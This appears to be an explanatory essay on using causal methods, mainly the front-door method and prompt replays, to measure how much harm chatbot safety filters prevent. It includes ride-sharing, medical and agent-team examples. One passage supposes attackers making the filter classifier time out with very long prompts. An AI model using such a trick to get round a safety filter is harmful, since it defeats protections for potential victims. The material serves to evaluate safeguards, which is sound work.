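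Reruns also allow a check that RAW doesn't. Of the prompts that the model refuses in 70% of reruns, it should have refused about 70% in the original conversations. If it refused only 40%, the reruns don't reproduce the system that users faced. The company may have updated the model or changed its hidden instructions, or the log may omit part of the original input. This check would be useful for the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, whose refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 25.4% within five months in Kireyev's data. He found that accounting for the date barely changed his estimate, and concluded that riskier prompts explained the rise. Rerunning early and late prompts under the same conditions would test that explanation.

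The same judge should label the original replies and the reruns, because using a stricter judge for one set would make the model seem to have changed. The developer also has to keep old versions of the model available. Athey and colleagues note that AI companies have kept many of their old versions, though not all, and that anyone can preserve an open model indefinitely.

Rerunning a prompt removes the need to guess how likely a refusal was. It doesn't show what users do on other services, and it doesn't prevent one attempt from influencing the next. Other methods can use the regenerated text itself, but here only the share of refusals matters. If that share is 100%, there are no answered requests to compare with the refused ones. This will often happen with the worst requests, and it always happens with requests flagged by a filter that scores consistently and blocks everything it flags.

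## Shared rides and chatbot filters: the front-door method

A flag can reduce harm only by triggering something else, such as a block. Even if a classifier scores text consistently, chance may affect whether a block follows. The *front-door method* uses this chance variation. The analyst estimates the effect of the treatment (the flag) on a mediator (the block), then the effect of the mediator on the outcome (harm), and combines the two without measuring the hidden confounder.

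No published study appears to have used the front-door method to estimate a deployed chatbot filter's effect on harm. The evidence on how well the method works comes from studies of ride-hailing, emergency medicine and job training.

### Three conditions and two steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the method in 1995. His standard example is the effect of smoking on lung cancer, with tar in the lungs as the mediator. Suppose some unrecorded trait makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. The front-door method still gives the right answer under three conditions:

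1. Smoking affects cancer only through tar.
2. Nothing unrecorded affects both smoking and tar.
3. Among smokers, and among non-smokers, nothing unrecorded affects both tar and cancer.

The hidden trait can influence smoking and cancer as strongly as we like, so long as it has no influence on tar except through smoking. With invented numbers, for a population in which half the people smoke:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
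|---|---|---|
| Share with tar | 80% | 10% |
| Cancer rate with tar | 18% | 12% |
| Cancer rate without tar | 8% | 2% |

The first step compares smokers with non-smokers. The share of people with tar is 70 percentage points higher among smokers, and under the second condition, smoking causes this difference.

The second step compares people with and without tar, separately for smokers and non-smokers, because people with tar are mostly smokers and therefore more likely to have the hidden trait. Tar raises the cancer rate by 10 points in both groups, and under the third condition this effect is causal too. Under the first condition, smoking affects cancer only through tar, so smoking raises the cancer rate by 0.70 × 10 = 7 points. The raw gap between smokers and non-smokers is 13 points (16% against 3%), and the other 6 points come from the hidden trait.

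If tar had different effects on smokers and non-smokers, the analyst would average them according to the size of each group. In general, for treatment x, mediator m and outcome y:

```
step 1:    P(m if we set x)  =  P(m | x)
step 2:    P(y if we set m)  =  sum over x′ of  P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)
combined:  P(y if we set x)  =  sum over m of   P(m | x) × P(y if we set m)
```

Here x′ stands for each treatment group in turn. The effect is the last line with x = 1 minus the last line with x = 0. Step 2 uses the outcome in all four combinations of treatment and mediator, so positivity requires some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with tar.

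In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) tested the front-door method on 100,000 simulated cases that met its conditions. The true effect was 0.25. A regression that ignored the hidden confounder gave 0.454, and the front-door method gave 0.254.

The front-door method's conditions are harder to meet in real cases. Smoking may cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and a hazardous workplace may cause both tar in the lungs and cancer. The economist Guido Imbens raised these objections, and Bellemare and colleagues, who cite him, looked for a case where the conditions are more plausible.

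### Shared rides in Chicago

Uber and Lyft let customers book a car to themselves or pay less by agreeing to share it with a stranger. Customers who agree to share tip less often, and many drivers think sharing is the reason. But the cheaper ride may attract people who don't like spending money and would have tipped less often anyway.

Bellemare and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with public data on about 95.7 million Chicago rides from 2019. The treatment is authorising a shared ride, the mediator is actually sharing it, and the outcome is whether the customer tips. Frugality is the hidden confounder.

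| Type of ride | Rides | Share with a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Booked solo | 77.0 million | 20.4% |
| Sharing authorised, shared | 13.1 million | 8.6% |
| Sharing authorised, not shared | 5.6 million | 9.2% |

About 30% of customers who agreed to share rode alone because the app found nobody to match them with. They had the same kind of trip as customers who booked solo, yet tipped less than half as often. This suggests that the type of customer matters much more than the sharing. In the front-door calculation, agreeing to share leads to sharing 70% of the time, and sharing is associated with a tipping rate 0.6 percentage points lower, so the estimated effect of agreeing to share is 0.70 × −0.6, or about −0.4 points. The raw gap between customers who agreed to share and those who booked solo is −11.7 points.

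This calculation assumes that being matched is a matter of luck. The app can match a customer only if someone else nearby has also agreed to share and is going the same way. According to Uber's terms of use, an algorithm matches customers based on the time of day, the volume of requests and the supply of drivers. These factors don't include the customer's attitude to money, but time and place could still affect both matches and tips. For example, when a baseball game ends at Wrigley Field, matches may become more likely while traffic makes the ride worse, which could reduce tips.

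The researchers therefore compared rides between the same two of Chicago's 77 community areas within the same two hours of the same day. They also controlled for the fare. The table shows the estimated effect of authorising a shared ride on the share of customers who tip, in percentage points:

| Controls | Naive estimate | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.7 | −0.4 |
| Fare | −9.8 | −0.6 |
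| Time and place | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Fare, time and place | −6.3 | −0.8 |

With all the controls, the front-door estimate is about an eighth of the naive one. The pattern is similar for the size of the tip and for the tip as a share of the fare. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that customers' selection into sharing explains most of the gap.

That conclusion is hard to avoid. If authorising a shared ride reduced tipping by 6.3 points, customers who authorised one would otherwise have tipped on about 15% of their rides. When they authorised sharing but rode alone, they tipped on only 9.2%.

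The figure of −0.8 is less secure. Customers who agreed to share paid an average of $9.83 if they were matched and $9.36 if they weren't, compared with $13.39 for a solo booking. They therefore seem to get the discount for authorising sharing, whether or not they are matched. A lower fare may lead to a lower tip, in which case the treatment would affect the outcome without going through the mediator. Bellemare and colleagues treat the fare as a cause of the customer's choice, because customers see both prices before they choose. But the fare a customer pays also depends on that choice. Comparing matched with unmatched customers can't show the effect of a discount that both groups received.

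Longer trips may also give the app more time to find a match, and people may tip differently on them. Controlling for the fare should remove much of this bias, but perhaps not all of it. With so many rides, the statistical margin of error is tiny, so the main uncertainty is how much biases like this one affect the estimate. Even a small bias would matter, because the estimate depends on a difference of only about one point between matched and unmatched customers.

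### Flag, block, harm

Bellemare and colleagues suggest looking for other technology products where users choose the treatment and an algorithm then determines the mediator. In a chatbot filter, users don't choose to be flagged, but their intent affects whether they are:

| | Ride-hailing | Chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Authorising a shared ride | Flag |
| Hidden confounder | Frugality | Intent |
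| Mediator | Sharing the car | Block |
| Outcome | Tip | Harm |
| Treated cases without the mediator | 30% | 20% in the invented example |

Nobody who books a solo ride ends up sharing, and the filter never blocks a conversation it hasn't flagged. Statisticians call this *one-sided noncompliance*. It violates the positivity assumption of the full front-door formula, because step 2 requires the harm rate for conversations that the filter blocked without flagging. The analyst therefore can't estimate the effect of flagging an average conversation.

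The effect on the flagged conversations is still within reach. The log already shows how much harm followed them with the filter on, so the analyst only has to work out how much would have followed without a flag. If a flag matters only because it can lead to a block, a flagged conversation that escapes the block should turn out as it would have without the flag. The unblocked flags can then stand in for all the flagged conversations:

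```
effect on the flagged
   = share of flags followed by a block
     × (harm rate if blocked − harm rate if not blocked)
   = 0.8 × (4.66% − 23.31%)
   = −14.9 points
```

This is the true value, and the calculation doesn't use the unflagged conversations. *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (Glynn and Kashin, 2018) shows that, in general, the untreated group isn't needed when noncompliance is one-sided. Leaving out the unflagged conversations could save a developer a great deal of work, because measuring harm may involve matching conversations to fraud reports or contacting users. In the invented example, the developer would need to follow up 7,800 conversations instead of 100,000.

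One-sided noncompliance also removes the need to assume the second front-door condition. The filter never blocks an unflagged conversation, so the analyst knows that the chance of a block without a flag is zero and doesn't have to estimate it from other users. The analyst must still assume that the flag affects harm only through the block and that, among flagged conversations, nothing unrecorded affects both the block and harm.

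In this form, the front-door method compares blocked flags with unblocked ones and multiplies the difference by the share that were blocked. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on why some flags didn't lead to a block. If long texts and busy periods cause time-outs, the analyst could compare flagged conversations of similar length from the same few minutes, much as Bellemare and colleagues compared rides from the same place and time. Microsoft's "annotate only" customers would be a worse source of unblocked flags. Their filters never block anything, so the analyst would be comparing them with other businesses, whose users may have quite different intentions. Skipping a few blocks at random would be the best source, for harms where that is acceptable.

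### When blocks depend on intent

Some systems may act only on the most serious flags, which would make blocks more common for malicious conversations. Suppose that in the invented example the system blocks 90% of flagged malicious conversations and 50% of flagged benign ones. Or suppose attackers learn to make the classifier time out by sending very long prompts, so the system blocks only 70% of flagged malicious conversations but 95% of flagged benign ones.

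| | Blocks unrelated to intent | 90% malicious, 50% benign | 70% malicious, 95% benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after a block | 4.66% | 5.17% | 4.32% |
| Harm after an unblocked flag | 23.31% | 12.60% | 28.62% |
| Front-door estimate | −14.9 | −6.0 | −18.4 |
| True effect on the flagged | −14.9 | −16.7 | −13.1 |

In the middle column, the filter is more effective than before but appears much less effective. It has blocked most of the malicious conversations, so the ones that get through are mostly benign and make the unfiltered harm rate look low. In the last column, the flagged conversations that get through are unusually malicious, so the filter looks more effective than it is.

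Glynn and Kashin derive formulas for the bias of the front-door method when its conditions fail, so that an analyst can compare it with the bias of ordinary adjustment. For the filter, the comparison is simple. Without any blocks, harm would have followed 23.3% of flagged conversations. The front-door method estimates this rate from the unblocked flags, and the naive comparison estimates it from the unflagged conversations. With blocks after 90% of malicious and 50% of benign flags:

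```
front-door error  =  23.3 − 12.6  =  +10.7 points
naive error       =  23.3 −  2.3  =  +21.0 points
```

The front-door estimate of −6.0 is badly wrong, but the naive estimate of +4.3 has the wrong sign. The front-door method does better here because flagged conversations that weren't blocked resemble blocked ones more closely than unflagged conversations do.

A biased estimate is still useful if the developer knows the direction of the error. If the developer is sure that malicious flags are at least as likely to lead to a block as benign ones, harm after unblocked flags can't overstate the harm there would have been without the filter, so the filter reduces harm by at least 6.0 points. Glynn and Kashin similarly find that their formulas can sometimes narrow the range of possible effects. But the developer would need a good reason to be sure of the direction, since attackers who exploit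 time-outs reverse it.

The method also fails if a flag affects harm in some way other than through a block. Suppose blocks are unrelated to intent, but every flag also counts towards an account warning, which reduces harm by 2 points whether or not the flag leads to a block. The true effect of a flag is now −16.9 points. The front-door estimate is still −14.9, because it relies on the difference in harm between blocked and unblocked flags, which the warning doesn't change.

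Bellemare and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with two separate mediators. The total effect was 0.50, but leaving out one mediator gave an estimate of 0.246, the part that passed through the other. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, note that the front-door formula can still measure this kind of indirect effect without assuming a single route, although it then requires a different assumption. A developer deciding whether to keep blocking flagged conversations may find the effect of the blocks alone more useful than the total effect.

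### Are the conditions ever met?

The usual objection to the front-door method is that its conditions almost never hold. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) gives this concern as the main reason the method has received little attention. Bellemare and colleagues found only two earlier published applications in social science, both by Glynn and Kashin, who acknowledged that the conditions didn't hold in their data.

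One of these applications is valuable because its estimate can be compared with the result of an earlier experiment. Glynn and Kashin studied a job training programme in which some people enrolled but never showed up. Enrolment is the treatment, showing up is the mediator, and earnings are the outcome. People who show up are presumably more motivated than those who don't, and motivation probably affects earnings too, which violates the third condition.

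In a 2017 paper, Glynn and Kashin reported that their techniques could recover the experimental benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues more cautiously describe the result as close to the benchmark but not identical. Glynn and Kashin used an extended version of the method, which adds a parallel-trends assumption to deal with a confounded mediator. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the basic method would have worked. It is also weak evidence about filters, because people who want malware may try to get round a block, while people who skip a training course aren't trying to get round it.

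In a more recent medical application, Guo and colleagues reanalysed data on 768 stroke patients in Berlin. Of these, 588 received care from a mobile stroke unit, an ambulance equipped to treat strokes before the patient reaches the hospital, and the rest received conventional emergency care. The mediators were whether patients received a clot-dissolving drug and how soon after dispatch they received it. The outcome was disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

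The estimated effect was an improvement of 0.08 points on that scale, with an interval from an improvement of 0.47 to a deterioration of 0.31. This is too imprecise to show whether the units help. Guo and colleagues argue that the mediators plausibly capture the whole effect because the units are meant to speed up treatment. But a specialised crew might also diagnose patients better or choose a more suitable hospital, and the method would miss those benefits. The same problem could arise with a safety filter, which is meant to stop harmful answers but may also deter or annoy people.

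Some of Pearl's conditions may be stricter than necessary. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) shows that the front-door formula also gives the right answer for some causal diagrams that violate them, and it provides weaker sufficient conditions. The formula can therefore be used with more diagrams, but the analyst still has to know which diagram is correct.

### Testing the conditions

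Data on the treatment, mediator and outcome alone aren't enough to tell whether the front-door conditions hold. Guo and colleagues develop tests that also use an *anchor*, a pre-treatment variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and the mediator. If the conditions hold, the anchor should be unrelated to the outcome each case would have had if the mediator were set to a fixed value.

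For a filter, the anchor could be a random choice between two classifiers. Suppose the developer uses the invented classifier for half of all conversations and a stricter one, which flags 80% of malicious and 5% of benign conversations, for the other half. For each half, the analyst estimates how much harm would have occurred if the filter had blocked nothing:

```
harm without blocks
   = share flagged   × harm rate after unblocked flags
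   + share unflagged × harm rate in unflagged conversations
```

Random assignment gives both halves the same mix of users, so the two estimates should agree:

| | Invented classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks unrelated to intent | 3.90% | 3.90% |
| Blocks after 90% of malicious and 50% of benign flags | 3.06% | 2.53% |

In the first row, both estimates are correct. In the second, both are too low, and the stricter classifier gives the worse estimate because the calculation relies more heavily on its unblocked flags. Even without a record of intent, the analyst would see from the disagreement between the two estimates that something was wrong.

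A real test of the front-door assumptions needs a lot of data. Guo and colleagues compared three versions of their test in simulations where some of the statistical models were deliberately wrong. The most robust version raised a false alarm in 2% to 7% of runs. When hidden factors influenced the mediator, it detected the problem in only 9% of runs with 500 cases, 48% with 4,000 and 81% with 10,000. It was much better at detecting a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, which it found in 53% of runs with 500 cases and 100% with 4,000.

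The other two versions were less reliable in these simulations. One raised a false alarm in at least 76% of runs in one scenario because it relied on an incorrect model of the mediator. Passing the most robust test with a few thousand cases would be weak evidence that blocks are unrelated to intent, though failing it would be more informative if the anchor is valid. A random choice of classifier would be a particularly good anchor, as long as the classifiers affect harm only through flags and blocks.

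### When the mediator is the model's answer

If a filter blocks every conversation it flags, the analyst has no flagged conversations that went unblocked to use. The analyst might instead be able to use a mediator further along the chain, such as the text the model writes. Bellemare and colleagues show that when several mediators lie one after another on a single route, the analyst can use any one of them.

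Some flags also work through the text without blocking anything. One of the measures on Anthropic's list is to add instructions that steer the model's reply. The flag then changes the model's draft answer, and the draft affects what the user does. The diagram would look like this:

```
intent → prompt → flag → draft → harm
prompt → draft
intent → harm
```

Because of the prompt, two of the front-door conditions fail by definition. The prompt affects both the flag and the draft, which violates the second condition. The third fails because, even among conversations with the same flag, intent affects the draft through the prompt and also affects harm directly.

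Suppose the added instructions have no effect. The classifier flags every request for malware and no questions about sourdough. The model writes usable malware for half of the malware requests, with or without the instructions, and a usable answer raises the harm rate by 24 points. An analyst who ignores the prompt will find usable malware in 50% of flagged conversations and in none of the unflagged ones. Multiplying 0.50 by 24 suggests that the flag increases harm by 12 points, when it has no effect.

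The obvious solution is to compare only conversations with the same prompt. Intent then no longer confounds the second step, because the model samples its drafts at random, and differences between drafts for the same prompt are unrelated to intent, just as with refusals.

But the first step becomes impossible if the classifier is deterministic. To estimate the harm that flagged conversations would have caused without a flag, the analyst needs two quantities for each prompt and each possible draft:

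```
P(draft | prompt, no flag)  ×  harm rate given draft, prompt and flag
```

The log doesn't contain the first quantity, because the classifier flags every copy of that prompt. Sampling produces different drafts, but the model writes all of them under the same flag. Holding the prompt fixed therefore removes all variation in the treatment, but leaving it out creates confounding. Collecting more conversations solves neither problem.

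A block avoids this difficulty because, by design, the filter has zero chance of blocking without a flag. The design doesn't determine what draft the model would write without one. If the developer changes the classifier's rules, the log may contain the same prompt both with and without a flag, as could have happened with biology questions to Fable 5. But those conversations would come from different months, and the users and the model may have changed. The developer can also run the model again on the same prompt without the flag and see what it writes, which Uber and Lyft can't do with their customers.

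## Generated text and agents' work as mediators

A developer can run a chatbot on a stored prompt with the filter on, run it again with the filter off, and compare the two outputs. To estimate from this comparison how much harm the filter prevents, the developer also has to know how much harm each output leads to, and the filter must affect harm only through the output.

### Choosing a model and rating its text

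*The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis, studies a similar problem, in which users choose an AI model and then rate what it writes. A hidden trait of the user affects both the choice and the rating. For example, someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its summaries highly.

```
hidden trait → model → text → rating
hidden trait → rating
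prompt → model, text and rating
```

In an invented example, everyone sends the same prompt. Half of the users like brevity and half like detail. A terse model writes a short text 90% of the time, and a wordy model does so 20% of the time.

| | Users who like brevity | Users who like detail |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose the terse model | 80% | 20% |
| Rating of a short text | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rating of a long text | 0.5 | 0.7 |

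In the log, the terse model averages 0.76 and the wordy model 0.61. But either model would average 0.60 if everyone had to use it. The terse model looks better only because its users tend to like what it writes.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data. The first is a large log in which users chose the model themselves. The second is a small experiment that assigns models at random. The third is a simulator, which reruns any of the models on stored prompts. They make five assumptions:

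- **A1:** The experiment assigns models at random.
- **A2:** On replay, a model writes each text as often as it would have in live use, and writes nothing that it couldn't have written in the experiment.
- **A3:** Given the prompt, the text and the user's hidden trait, ratings are the same in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
- **A4:** Given the prompt and the model, the hidden trait has no influence on the text.
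- **A5:** The prompts in the experiment are representative of those the developer cares about.

Their diagram adds a sixth, which is that the choice of model affects the rating only through the text. Under these assumptions, their theorem gives the value of each model in the experiment:

```
r(prompt, text)       = average rating of that text, for that prompt,
                        in the experiment
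value(prompt, model)  = average of r(prompt, text) over the texts
                        the model writes on replay
```

The proof has four steps. First, users of each model in the experiment are a representative mix (A1), and the text a user sees depends on the hidden trait only through the model (A4), so the people who saw any given text are also a representative mix of those who sent the prompt. In the example, short and long texts each get an average rating of 0.60 from such a mix. Second, these ratings would still apply if everyone used one model (A3). Third, the analyst can use replays to find out how often the model writes each text (A2). The terse model's value is therefore 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.60. Fourth, the analyst can average over the prompts in the experiment (A5).

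Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both the experiment and the simulator, but with unlimited data the experiment alone would be enough for the models the theorem covers. Random assignment makes each model's average rating a fair measure of its value. Replays are useful because experiments are small, and a rating of one model's text is also evidence about another model that writes similar texts.

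### Could the log be enough?

Under Jin and Syrgkanis's own assumptions, a log can identify each model's value without randomisation, although they also state that this is impossible however large the log. With the prompt held fixed, their diagram meets the front-door conditions, with the text as the mediator. The log alone then determines each model's value, provided that every model people chose could have produced each text.

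Their appendix explains why they think the log falls short. Even among people who sent the same prompt and saw the same text, those who chose the model themselves aren't a representative mix. This is correct. In the example, short texts average 0.71 in the log and long ones 0.65, although a representative mix of users would give both 0.60. But the front-door method also separates the ratings by model:

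| | Rating by terse model's users | Rating by wordy model's users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Long text | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Half of the users choose each model, so the analyst gives the two columns equal weight and gets the right answer without an experiment.

This calculation requires the terse model to sometimes write long texts and the wordy model to sometimes write short ones. That condition is easy to meet when there are only two kinds of text, but real replies rarely repeat word for word. If a reply is 200 tokens long and a second model would have chosen each token with a probability of 70%, the chance of the second model writing the same reply is about 1 in 10³¹.

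The analyst could group texts into categories, such as short and long, but this works only if texts in the same category have the same effect whichever model wrote them. An experiment doesn't require the models' texts to overlap, because it shows how a representative mix of users rates the terse model's texts even if the wordy model would never write them. So randomisation is almost essential for long texts, but the log may be enough for outputs that are easy to classify.

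### Tests with small experiments

To test how best to combine the sources, Jin and Syrgkanis stored summaries of 48 news articles by 20 summarisation systems. An AI judge rated each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers invented four types of user who weighted these qualities differently, then drew artificial logs and experiments from the stored summaries. Each method had to recommend a system for articles it hadn't seen. The table shows how far the recommended system's score fell below the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

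| Cases in the log, cases in the experiment | Log only | Experiment only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 and 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 and 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 and 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Using the log alone worked surprisingly well, perhaps because biased ratings can still rank the systems roughly correctly. With 200 randomised cases, the experiment-only method did about as well. But many of these differences may be noise, since the experiment-only method's loss fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, even though that method ignores the log.

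A separate simulation had a known true answer. With 100 randomised cases and 20,000 logged ones, the experiment-only method was best in all five settings with confounding, again by small margins.

Measuring a filter's effect is more like estimating each system's average score than choosing the best system, and estimating the scores was harder. With 800 randomised cases spread over the 20 systems, the typical error was 0.060 using only the experiment and 0.048 using only the log. The best method, with an error of 0.019, described each summary by a few features derived from other stored information and used the experiment to learn how those features relate to the score.

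Such features help only if they are related to the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis ran a second test on software patches, with features such as a patch's size. Their method did slightly better than log-based methods when the score depended on the patch's size and focus, but much worse when the score depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the bug. Similarly, a chatbot developer might use an AI judge's rating of how dangerous a text looks, which could be a poor predictor of whether anyone gets hurt.

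Neither test used a real log of people's choices or a live experiment, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a randomised trial.

### Replaying prompts with the filter on and off

For a chatbot filter, the mediator is the displayed output, the outcome is harm and the hidden trait is the user's intent. As with refusals, people who sent the same prompt have the same mix of intents on average, whichever output they saw, so analysts can use the log to estimate how often harm follows each output. They can also replay prompts without the filter to see what the model would have written.

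This works best for a filter that adds cautionary instructions to the model's input instead of blocking the answer. Suppose the filter adds them to every malware request, and the requests are otherwise alike:

| | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Usable malware, with the instructions | 10% | Log |
| Usable malware, without them | 50% | Replay |
| Harm after a usable answer | 30% | Log |
| Harm after an unusable answer | 6% | Log |

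```
effect of the instructions = (0.10 − 0.50) × (30 − 6) = −9.6 points
```

The developer can make this estimate without sending anyone an unprotected answer, because the instructions sometimes fail and so the log includes some cases where harm followed usable malware.

The estimate is weakest in treating all "usable" answers alike, because malware that the model writes despite the instructions may be cruder than what it writes without them. If harm would follow 40% of usable answers written without the instructions, the true effect is −14.6 points and the estimate is a third too small. The developer could check for this by asking experts to compare the two sets of answers without telling them which is which.

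If a filter blocks every flagged request, the log contains no flagged users who received an answer. Replaying the blocked requests through the model shows what those users would have read, but not what they would have done with it. To estimate that, the developer still needs some flagged users who received an answer, whether because the filter timed out or because the developer let through a small random share of flagged requests.

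Replaying blocked requests without the filter can narrow down where the filter made a difference. Suppose the model would have refused 70% of them anyway. If a block and a refusal affect users the same way, the filter made a difference only to the other 30%. A lottery could leave out requests the model almost always refuses, because they would reveal little about the filter.

### When the conversation continues

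Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to a single exchange because A4 generally fails in longer conversations. Malicious users are more likely to rephrase a request after a refusal, so intent affects what the model writes next.

Suppose a developer randomly switches the filter off for half of the conversations that begin with a particular message. Half of the people who send it are malicious. The analyst treats the whole conversation as the mediator and records whether it ever produced a usable answer:

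| | Malicious users | Benign users |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer, filter off | 90% | 20% |
| Usable answer, filter on | 30% | 5% |
| Harm with a usable answer | 30% | 1% |
| Harm without one | 6% | 0.2% |

Harm follows 14.0% of conversations with the filter off and 6.7% with it on, so the filter's true effect is −7.3 points.

An analyst who estimates the effect through the mediator gets a different result. The filter reduces the share of conversations with a usable answer from 55% to 17.5%. Across the whole experiment, harm follows 25.0% of conversations with a usable answer and 2.0% of those without one. Multiplying the two differences gives an estimated effect of −8.6 points. This overstates the reduction because malicious users are more likely to keep going until they get a usable answer, so part of the gap between 25.0% and 2.0% comes from their intent.

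Using only the first reply as the mediator would avoid this problem, but the filter also changes later replies, so the first reply would not carry the filter's whole effect. The developer also cannot replay the rest of the conversation, because the user wrote each stored message in response to a particular reply. If the replay replaces an answer with a refusal, a stored follow-up such as "now add a password stealer" no longer makes sense.

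A developer who has randomly assigned whole conversations to be filtered or unfiltered doesn't need a mediator and can compare harm between the two groups. Without such an experiment, the developer could treat each reply as a separate case, with the conversation so far as its prompt. This measures the effect of filtering one reply while leaving later filtering unchanged, which is usually smaller than the effect of filtering the whole conversation.

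### Reasoning as a mediator

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this text as a front-door mediator between the prompt and the answer. Their hidden confounder is bias the model picked up in training, such as an association between certain phrases and certain answers. They want to remove this bias's influence without access to the model's internals.

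The method first samples many chains of thought for the same question and groups similar ones. It uses the size of each group to estimate how likely that line of reasoning is. It then takes one typical chain from each group and shows the model worked examples with similar reasoning, including wrong and corrected versions. The model improves the chain and answers several times, and a weighted vote decides the final answer.

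The front-door conditions are doubtful here because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so a bias from its training could easily affect both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this confounding to simplify the diagram. They argue that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step.

The written reasoning may not carry the whole effect of the prompt either. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 which found that a model's answer doesn't necessarily follow from its stated reasoning. The model may instead rely on reasoning it doesn't write down, which they treat as part of the confounder. But if this unwritten reasoning depends on the prompt, it is a second mediator, and the front-door method misses any effect that passes through it. The cited research predates today's models, which may rely more or less on their written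 reasoning.

A more basic problem is that the model's training isn't a confounder here, because a confounder has to affect the treatment, and training doesn't affect which prompt a researcher sends. A researcher can measure how a prompt affects the model's answers by running it many times. The bias that Zhang and colleagues want to remove is part of that effect, so their method doesn't estimate the prompt's effect, though it may still produce better answers.

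*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes one of the conditions. When a model answers questions from supplied documents, the documents can influence both the question and the reasoning, so the paper's *conditional* front-door method holds the documents fixed. The method still assumes that the hidden bias doesn't directly affect the reasoning.

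They then treat the question as a constant and drop the step that averages over other questions. That is the step that deals with the hidden confounder. Without it, the reasoning cancels out of their formula:

```
sum over reasoning and documents of
    P(reasoning | question, documents)
    × P(answer | reasoning, question, documents)
    × P(documents)

=  sum over documents of
    P(answer | question, documents) × P(documents)
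```

The second line is ordinary adjustment for the documents, which doesn't correct for the model's hidden bias. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace names and other details in the documents with invented ones and measure how often the answer changes. This is a reasonable test of whether the model is using the documents, but it doesn't estimate the probability of an answer, which is the quantity in their formula.

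With their method, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave exactly the right answer 48.4% of the time on average across four sets of questions, compared with 46.3% with the method of Zhang and colleagues and 45.3% with a simple majority vote. These results show that the method is useful for answering questions, but they don't test whether it recovers a causal effect. In *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also say that the standard front-door method doesn't apply when the question is fixed, and they judge their own variant by its accuracy.

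A developer who can edit a model's reasoning can find out more directly how much of an effect passes through that reasoning. Suppose a cautionary instruction raises the refusal rate from 30% to 80%. The developer removes the instruction but makes the model continue from the reasoning it wrote with the instruction in place. If the model now refuses 60% of requests, 30 of the 50 points come through the reasoning and the other 20 come some other way. However, a model may behave oddly when it has to continue from reasoning that doesn't fit its instructions.

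### Safety roles in teams of AI agents

Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't make the mediator random. For example, in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 400 synthetic patient records and asked them to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

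The ordinary team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Each programmer built one part of the software. On average, these teams caught fewer sepsis cases than an agent working alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the gap was 59 percentage points.

The researchers also tried several changes to the team. In one, the manager made a programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to edit anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work.

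Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that no one in the ordinary team felt responsible for the finished product. They had another AI model read the transcripts of 1,054 runs and record three behaviours: whether any agent tested the complete software on real data, discovered that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. They then estimated each change's effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, with and without controlling for these behaviours:

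| Compared with the ordinary team | Total effect | Effect left after controls | Share "mediated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +0.264 | +0.064 | 76% |
| Safety document | +0.152 | +0.144 | 6% |
| Lead and document | +0.318 | +0.120 | 62% |
| Group chat | +0.125 | +0.032 | 74% |
| Single agent | +0.241 | +0.039 | 84% |

Appointing a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Of these, 20 points (95% interval 11 to 31) were the indirect effect, which came through the three behaviours, and the other 6 were the direct effect. The document seems to work differently, and the researchers think it makes agents more cautious when they design their own parts.

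Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team's organisation at random, so its total effect is causal. But they only observed whether agents tested the software, discovered harm or tried to fix it. Something else about a run could have affected both those behaviours and the final score, so they don't call the mediated share causal.

For example, some managers may happen to divide up the work well, which makes problems easier to fix and also produces better software from the start. Suppose this happens in half of all runs, and that attempted fixes achieve nothing at all:

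| | Ordinary team | Team with a safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a fix, good plan | 40% | 100% |
| Attempts a fix, poor plan | 0% | 40% |
| Sepsis cases caught, good plan | 80% | 100% |
| Sepsis cases caught, poor plan | 40% | 60% |

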